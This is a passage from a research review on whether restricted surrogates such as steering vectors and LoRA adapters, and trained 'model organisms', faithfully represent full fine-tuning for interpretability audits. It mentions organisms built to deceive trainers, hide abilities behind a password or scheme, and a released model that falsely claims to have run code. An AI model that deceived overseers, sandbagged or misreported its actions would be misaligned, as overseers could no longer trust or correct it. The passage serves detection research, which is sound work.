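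Tracing also requires access to the target. If someone has already run full fine-tuning, the extrapolation is attributive in Khosrowi's sense, and researchers can compare intermediate stages, as Meral and colleagues did with their image models. If a surrogate is meant to replace an expensive training run, the extrapolation is predictive, and there is no full run to compare it with. Researchers could partly test the surrogate on smaller models or shorter runs, much like testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes, but they would then have to extrapolate from those results to the full run.

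Agreement among several surrogates is weaker evidence than agreement among several species, because the surrogates may all be misleading in the same way, as LoRA adapters of different ranks were in the insecure-code experiments. Steering vectors and policies over labelled features differ more from LoRA than LoRA adapters of different ranks differ from each other, so agreement across these methods would be stronger evidence. But these methods are also restricted, so they could still all be misleading in the same way.

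On the representational view, each claim about the fully tuned model needs its own local key. One possible key translates a steering vector into the fully tuned model's average activation shift. That key would have failed for Meral and colleagues' text-rendering vectors, which worked far better than the tuned model's average shift.

A surrogate needs none of these justifications if researchers use it as a source of hypotheses, which is how LaFollette and Shanks thought they should use animals. A rank-1 adapter that is active at the word "Wait" gives a reason to look for something similar in the fully tuned model. Testing the hypothesis still requires full fine-tuning, so the surrogate saves much less computation, but the researcher would know what to look for among billions of changed weights.

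## Do models trained to show a behaviour resemble models that acquire it in ordinary training?

Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued in 2023 for deliberately training AI models to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it, because there was hardly any strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model deceiving the people who train it. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this work to studies in which researchers create a disease in mice to understand it. Like a mouse bred to develop tumours, a model trained this way isn't typical of its kind, and its behaviour may only outwardly resemble what models acquire in ordinary training.

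Researchers can train every weight of a model organism, but they restrict the data and the training recipe. Often every example shows the same behaviour, and a few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough. Ordinary training teaches many things at once from far more data. Two models that behave alike may work differently inside, so conclusions about a model organism may not hold for an ordinary model, just as conclusions about a restricted surrogate may not hold for full fine-tuning.

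### What model organisms are for

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, distinguishes these types:

- Worst-case organisms make a safety problem as hard as possible in order to test a technique. An example is a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password.
- Natural organisms come from a plausible change to an ordinary training process, and show what that process could produce. Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is an example.
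- Constructed organisms have the feared property because researchers trained them directly to have it, for example by giving a model an explicit specification for scheming. Researchers hope to learn from them how a real case would behave.

Readers of the post objected that worst-case and constructed organisms overlap, since researchers optimise directly for the property in both. One reply was that only worst-case organisms have to be difficult, and only constructed ones have to behave like the real case. Ward suggests building constructed organisms by several independent methods to see whether they give the same results, as biologists do when they test several species.

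### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers also use model organisms to test interpretability methods, because they know what the method ought to find. These tests are misleading if the organisms are unusually easy to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on harmful advice, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

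The method compares the tuned model with the original on 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, it averages the shift in the middle-layer residual stream across the passages, which gives one vector δ per position.

Minder and colleagues translated δ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. They also added a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer was about a "cozy cat coffee".

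They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, using 50 prompts. An agent that had the results but sent no prompts succeeded for 82%.

The trace seems specific to narrow training. Chat tuning on varied data left little or no readable trace, and adapting vision-language models to a domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did. When Minder and colleagues compared a model organism with the original pretrained model, the difference included all of its chat training, but the narrow training still dominated the signal.

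They suspected overfitting, and tested this by replacing the part of the tuned model's activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them. A constant push towards the topic therefore lowers the loss on the training data but can raise it on other text. As in the worked example with two inputs, such a push does not raise the training loss until the data include inputs on which the model's behaviour should stay unchanged.

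Adding ordinary text to the training data supplies such inputs. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary text. Even 4,000 passages weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5 for any model. In the Llama model, 4,000 passages removed the trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well, so the trace may have weakened partly because the trained behaviour was weaker.

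### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *The Model Organism Lottery* by matching the models' behaviour before comparing their internals. They trained 61 models from two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and allowed every weight to change. Each model learned one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

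In the integrated method, one of seven training methods, the researchers altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs in OLMo's original preference training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. The other six methods taught the quirk in a separate stage afterwards. They used preference pairs, demonstrations or synthetic documents, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

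The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models for each quirk showed it about equally often. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared in other contexts and that a language model couldn't guess it from ordinary answers. They excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results because the OLMo versions failed this last check.

The table shows the remaining OLMo models with the submarine quirk. The last column is the average probability that the logit lens gave to words judged relevant to the quirk. The lens was applied to activation differences at the last layer, measured on ordinary conversations.

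| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Separate preference training, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Separate preference training, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The models showed the quirk at similar rates, but the probabilities differed by a factor of 20. The ranking also depends on the layer. The model trained on unmixed demonstrations ranked first at this layer but last one layer earlier, where its probability was 0.003.

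Szablewski and colleagues used three other reading methods:

- Steering added activation differences to the model, as Minder and colleagues had done.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform a vector.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words.

An investigator that used activation oracles and didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% for the integrated ones. Integrated models were also among the hardest to read with steering. With the logit lens, Italian food was an exception. Sparse autoencoders were of little use because, on unrelated prompts, they gave a result above the noise for only one of the twelve models tested.

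The comparison doesn't show which part of the integrated method makes models harder to read. The integrated submarine model was trained on about 385,000 preference pairs, while the unmixed model with separate preference training was trained on only 368, at four times the learning rate. The integrated model could be harder to read because of the many more ordinary examples, the lower learning rate or the absence of a separate final stage.

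Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two and hardly changed the result in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding, but they kept the number of fine-tuning examples fixed, so the behaviour weakened as they added ordinary text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held its strength roughly constant. The two studies also mixed in different data, and about 36% of the main collection used for mixing was duplicates.

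The source of the quirk data also mattered. New submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were generally harder to read than the originals at similar rates of the quirk. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read under most methods, so there was little room for variation.

### Learning a quirk from another model

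Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students by distillation, each on answers from a model that already had the quirk. Each student was a Gemma model with an OLMo teacher, or the reverse. Activation oracles revealed the quirk in students of trained teachers only 16.3% of the time, although the researchers had again matched how often the models showed the quirk.

| Teacher's training | Quirk identified in students |
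|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Preference pairs | 5.6% |

All the students learned by supervised training on written answers, so the type of loss can't explain these differences, but the text they learned from probably does. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original quirk data have an unnatural style, which makes models trained on them easier to read. A teacher's answers express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style, so a student doesn't pick up the unnatural one. But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Students were easier to read when their teachers had only been instructed to show it, although some of these students also showed the quirk more often in the wrong contexts.

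### Are more natural models harder to read?

Training a model to show a behaviour can damage it in ways unrelated to that behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several released collections of such models, called model organisms, and found that most had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than the original models. Among 18,584 outputs from organisms trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. One organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. A developer of that organism replied that they had trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the failure. Another reader argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow instructions less precisely.

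*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that less damaged models were easier to read with one method, the logit lens. One might have expected the opposite, because less damaged models have fewer unnatural traces. The logit lens gave more probability to words related to the quirk in models with better general knowledge (a rank correlation of +0.76), better conversation (+0.61) and reasoning that was harder to tell from the base model's (+0.58).

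These correlations only weakly support a general rule. They appeared only when the logit lens was applied to the organism's own activations. With activation differences, the correlations with knowledge and conversation were +0.16 and +0.01, and those for activation oracles were slightly negative. Wang and colleagues also found that preference-trained organisms usually did better than the others on general ability and on the logit lens, which accounts for most of the relationship.

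The readings were tiny, ranging from 0.00016 to 0.00087 for the submarine quirk. The words counted as relevant to that quirk included "/sub" and "rail", which may have nothing to do with submarines. The readings came from a middle layer where, without a comparison model, Szablewski and colleagues had found no signal above the noise. The integrated model had the highest of these readings but the lowest probability in the table based on differences.

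Wang and colleagues found a misleading correlation in another collection, Pando, whose models follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The rules of more capable models seemed easier to recover, but the same correlation appeared for an agent that saw only ten of a model's decisions and never examined the model itself. This happened because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to the models that learn them. When the researchers controlled for the complexity of the rule, the correlation largely disappeared.

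A better test was to retrain 80 of these models on the same rules with preference training. The models whose general abilities improved most tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. This comparison holds the rule fixed, but the retraining could have changed both ability and readability without one causing the other.

The direction of the relationship also varied in 163 models that Wang and colleagues trained to have biases in medical reasoning. Models with better medical knowledge gave more relevant words under the Jacobian lens for a bias about race (+0.49), while models that were better at conversation gave fewer for a bias about gender (−0.40). A model's general quality may therefore affect how readable it is, but natural models are not consistently easier or harder to read.

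### Existence proofs and hard cases

Model organisms can be useful without being representative. If a plausible training process produces a harmful behaviour once, that proves the behaviour is possible. The LoRA models that became misaligned after training on insecure code are existence proofs of this kind. But as a reader of Francis Rhys Ward's post pointed out, a model organism can never prove that a failure mode doesn't exist. It also can't show how common a failure is.

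If a safety technique works on a model organism that is harder to handle than any real model, it should also work on real models. Hubinger similarly describes model organisms as test cases for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. But this argument fails if the organism is easier to handle than the real system, and the evidence on narrow fine-tuning suggests that many organisms are easier to interpret. A method's success on them is then weak evidence that it would work on ordinary models, while its failure is more informative. Integrated and distilled organisms are better hard cases for activation oracles, though not necessarily for every method.

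A constructed organism needs to resemble the real case more closely, because researchers use it to learn how the real case works. Ward's proposal to look for agreement between independent methods is reasonable, but models can behave alike and still differ in how readable they are. In an online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect that their matched models also differ in behaviour beyond the rate they measured. They expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results from their integrated method. The researchers planted even the integrated quirks, so the experiments don't include a behaviour that arose unintentionally.

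### What this implies for restricted parameters

Models that behaved the same did not always have equally readable internals, so how easy a model is to read may partly depend on its training recipe. If a reading method finds "submarine" in one model but not in another, the models differ internally in some way, but they could still use the same mechanism for the quirk, with an additional constant trace in only one.

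These studies don't show whether restricting the parameters makes a model easier to read, because neither group compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data. Szablewski and colleagues trained all the weights of every model, and Wang and colleagues used LoRA for all the models they trained themselves. Full fine-tunes did differ in readability, though, which shows that a model can be unusually readable without any restriction on its parameters.

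A surrogate trained on a small or uniform dataset may differ from a model that acquires the same behaviour in ordinary training. For example, some of the readable directions in the rank-1 reasoning adapter might reflect the small set of solutions it learned from. A full fine-tune on the same solutions might contain those directions too, but a model that learned to reason from a much larger and more varied collection might not.

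## How can a surrogate be checked before it is trusted?

Six checks can expose a surrogate that has learned something different from full fine-tuning. Two of them, comparing behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and testing causes, require a fully fine-tuned model. The other four mostly require more surrogates, which take little compute to train. A hypothetical audit shows what each check can reveal.

### An invented audit

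Suppose a company plans to fine-tune an assistant on customer-support conversations in which staff rarely contradict customers. A researcher trains a steering vector on the same data with the same loss, and finds that it makes the model agree with users' false claims. She concludes that full fine-tuning teaches a general tendency to agree. To check this, she trains several other models on the same data. She gives each model 500 false claims in new support conversations and 500 in medical questions, and counts how often it agrees.

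| Model | Agrees in support conversations | Agrees in medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% |
| Steering vector | 46% | 38% |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 47% | 35% |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 49% | 27% |
| Rank-64 LoRA | 50% | 20% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50% | 18% |

In support conversations, the vector recovers 90% of the change full fine-tuning makes. In medical questions, which are unlike the training data, the vector adds 28 percentage points, while full fine-tuning adds 8. A gap like this counts against any broad conclusion from the surrogate, but the vector might still represent something the fully tuned model uses in support conversations.

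The training data never required the model to disagree with anyone, so the loss didn't penalise the vector for acting in every context. The researcher therefore adds medical conversations in which the assistant corrects false claims, and retrains both models because the added examples change the objective. The model with the vector now agrees with 30% of false claims in support conversations and 20% in medical questions, while the fully tuned model agrees with 49% and 6%. A surrogate fails this check if full fine-tuning can fit both kinds of example and the surrogate can't.

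In the LoRA rows, agreement in support conversations hardly changes as rank increases, but agreement in medical questions falls from 35% at rank 1 to 20% at rank 64. A finding that fades as the restriction loosens probably comes from the restriction. Each rank needs a suitable learning rate, because the effects of rank and learning rate are easily confused, as the experiments on insecure code showed. A finding that stays the same at every rank could still disappear when all the weights can change.

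Surrogates of different forms should also point to the same cause. If a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a policy over labelled features each suggest a different cause, at least some of those causes may reflect the form of the surrogate. Agreement is more convincing when the forms have little in common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that an earlier finding of convergent misalignment directions came entirely from low-rank fine-tunes of one released model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found no such convergence in a related setting. Directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, although adding them to a model produced misaligned answers more often than adding random vectors did.

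Cosine similarity alone isn't enough to tell whether two surrogates agree. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector that worked on a second set of questions without sharing a direction with the vector trained on that set. In another model, vectors for different sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour. A better test is to remove one surrogate's direction from the other and see whether the behaviour changes. In the audit, the steering vector and the rank-1 adapter's output direction have a cosine of only 0.2, but removing the vector's direction from the adapted model reduces its agreement in support conversations from 47% to 21%, so the two surrogates depend largely on the same cause.

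Finally, the researcher repeats the original training with different seeds. Models using each of five steering vectors agree with 33 to 43% of the medical claims, and three fully tuned models agree with 14 to 22%. These ranges are far enough apart that variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. If they had overlapped, she couldn't have attributed the gap to the restriction. A cause that appears with only one or two seeds would also be a poor guide to full fine-tuning.

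### Carrying the cause into the fully tuned model

These checks compare behaviour or compare surrogates with one another. To find out whether full fine-tuning uses the vector's direction, the researcher has to intervene on the fully tuned model, as Hu and colleagues did when they suppressed hesitation features. In one test, she replaces the model's activation along that direction with the base model's. In another, she adds the surrogate's vector to the fully tuned model. She repeats both tests with random directions.

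| Change to the fully tuned model | Agrees in support conversations | Agrees in medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18% |
| Vector's direction removed | 26% | 13% |
| Random direction removed | 49% | 18% |
| Vector added | 63% | 41% |
| Random vector added | 50% | 19% |

Removing the direction undoes 24 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning added in support conversations. The fully tuned model seems to depend on this direction, but something else accounts for the other 16 points. Adding the vector more than doubles agreement in medical questions, so the later layers can still turn it into agreement there. The fully tuned model has apparently learned to use the direction mainly in support conversations. The researcher found a real cause with the vector, but was wrong about how widely the fully tuned model uses it.

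If removing the direction had no more effect than removing a random one, that would count against the surrogate, although the model might have a backup mechanism for the behaviour. If adding the vector had no effect, its direction might accompany the behaviour without causing it. For example, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a classifier needed certain directions to recognise medical language models' failures, but adding those directions didn't reliably change the models' behaviour.

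### Can an intervention work through an unused pathway?

The main objection to these tests is that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

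The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. Swapping the activation along v from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The swap used variation in the first unit to activate the second, which makes it look as if v stores the input. Removing a direction can be just as misleading. Setting the activation along v to zero in the run with input 1 gives h = (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which makes it look as if the network had depended on v.

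Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. Each prompt names two people, says that one of them gave something away, and stops just before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it between two prompts changes the answer in a chosen way. They applied DAS to a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Swapping along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the block's entire activation slightly increased the preference for the right name.

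A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where steering vectors usually act, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output.

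In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to the toy network's third hidden unit, which carries the signal. Part of its direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This direction therefore fails the test, even though Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

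Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. The direction in the GPT-2 feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. In the experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction probably wouldn't work on other facts.

The reply shows that removing the ineffective part of a direction isn't a decisive test, but not that a successful swap reveals the computation the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network the distinction depends on which directions one treats as basic units. They think the choice is less arbitrary in a transformer, whose attention heads and feed-forward blocks perform different functions.

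Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods create activations that don't occur in ordinary runs. These activations are harmless for many purposes if they don't affect later computation, but they can also switch on hidden pathways. In one small constructed network, adding the average difference between two classes moved both examples of one class into the other. For one example it worked through a unit that the target class normally uses, and for the other through a unit that is otherwise always silent. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how unusual the activations are and to test interventions in several contexts.

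Measuring how unusual an activation is doesn't reliably identify the harmful cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps found by DAS worked mainly through those pathways. A steering vector is also found by optimisation, so it could work through hidden pathways in the same way.

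On this task, two measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Those successes often needed only a small change to the activations, which therefore looked more normal than those of genuine successes. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations usually vary together, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses this distance to flag suspicious interventions, so its warnings may be unreliable.

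Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They reran the intervention but kept each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the effect disappears, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

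In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. But when Liu and Chen excluded the main directions from the search, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. In both cases, the test could have missed pathways that use unusual combinations of normal values.

The researcher in the invented audit should therefore repeat her interventions while keeping each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs of the fully tuned model. She should not use the base model's ranges, because full fine-tuning may itself have activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues similarly argue that editing a fact in a model's weights may legitimately create a new route, but does not show that the fact was stored there before. If 20 of the 24 points lost in support conversations are still lost when the neurons stay in range, unusual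 activity in single neurons explains little of the result.

### If checking requires full training, why train the surrogate?

The most informative checks need a fully tuned model, so a researcher can't run them without first doing the full fine-tuning that the surrogate was meant to replace. This problem is called the extrapolator's circle.

One way to check a surrogate is to compare it with full fine-tuning on smaller models and extrapolate. Training compute on the same data grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so full runs at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters would together take about 16% of the compute of one run at 70 billion. A surrogate that fails at all three sizes is a poor choice for the larger model. Passing is less reassuring, because some differences appear only in larger models. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code, the trend across LoRA ranks was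 visible at 32 billion parameters but not at 7 or 14 billion.

A researcher could also check only the stages where restricted and full fine-tuning are most likely to differ, for example by training every weight in the single layer where a rank-1 adapter acts. This would show whether the low rank matters in that layer, and would need less memory than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning might make its main change in other layers. Restricting training to one layer can also alter what a model learns, as it did for adapters trained on out-of-context reasoning. Without some evidence from full fine-tuning, the researcher has to guess which stages are safe to skip.

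The most direct answer is to free all the weights but train them only briefly. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried this with Mistral-7B. They trained on 1% of the data for one pass, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and used the resulting weight change Δ to predict which components would matter after full fine-tuning. Their importance score E estimates how much the output depends on a component by comparing its activations on contrasting prompts. The prediction is

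E_final ≈ E_base + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ

Here θ is the base model's weights, S is the rate at which the score changes with the weights, and K sets how far to extend the short run. The predictions are averages over ten values of K. The next table gives the percentage of the fully tuned model's 50 most important components that also appeared in each top 50.

| Task | Base model | Short run alone | Short run, extrapolated |
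|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Choosing a name | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

A similar test on individual weights identified 30 to 34% of the top 50 with extrapolation, 20 to 26% with the base model and 18 to 20% with the short run alone. Extrapolation consistently helped but still missed about two thirds. Without knowing how much two separate full runs overlap, it is hard to say how much better a prediction could be.

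The method depended partly on full fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by comparing predictions with the fully tuned model's. They also trained a small network to choose K automatically, but that training used the same comparison. Every task had a one-token answer, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning or conversation.

If a short run shows the surrogate's change pointing in a very different direction from the first updates of full fine-tuning, the two methods have already begun to diverge. A match is weaker evidence that the surrogate can be trusted, because the methods can still diverge later in training.

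### Training a random fraction of the weights

A related method measures how well a model learns a behaviour when only some of its weights can change. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use it to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances. They train a randomly chosen fraction p of the weights on open examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and calculate

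R = score with fraction p trained / score with all trainable weights trained

If the model already has a tendency towards a behaviour, changing a small fraction of the trainable weights should be enough to bring it out. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which had appeared in an earlier large search of prompts. The difference disappeared when too few or all of the trainable weights could change.

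In the larger models, including this one, "all trainable weights" means a whole LoRA adapter, so R doesn't compare restricted training with full fine-tuning. Unlike the recovery fraction, R also doesn't subtract the base model's score. If the base model scored 0.30, and training raised the score to 0.32 with 5% of the weights and to 0.50 with all of them, R would be 0.64 even though the restricted run gained only a tenth as much. The missing subtraction matters less for behaviours that the base model rarely shows on the test prompts.

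R measures how easily a model learns a behaviour under a restriction, not whether restricted and unrestricted training use the same mechanism. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there. Their results suggest that a tight restriction can favour behaviours the base model already tends towards, so a researcher who studies only a small surrogate may underestimate what full fine-tuning can add.
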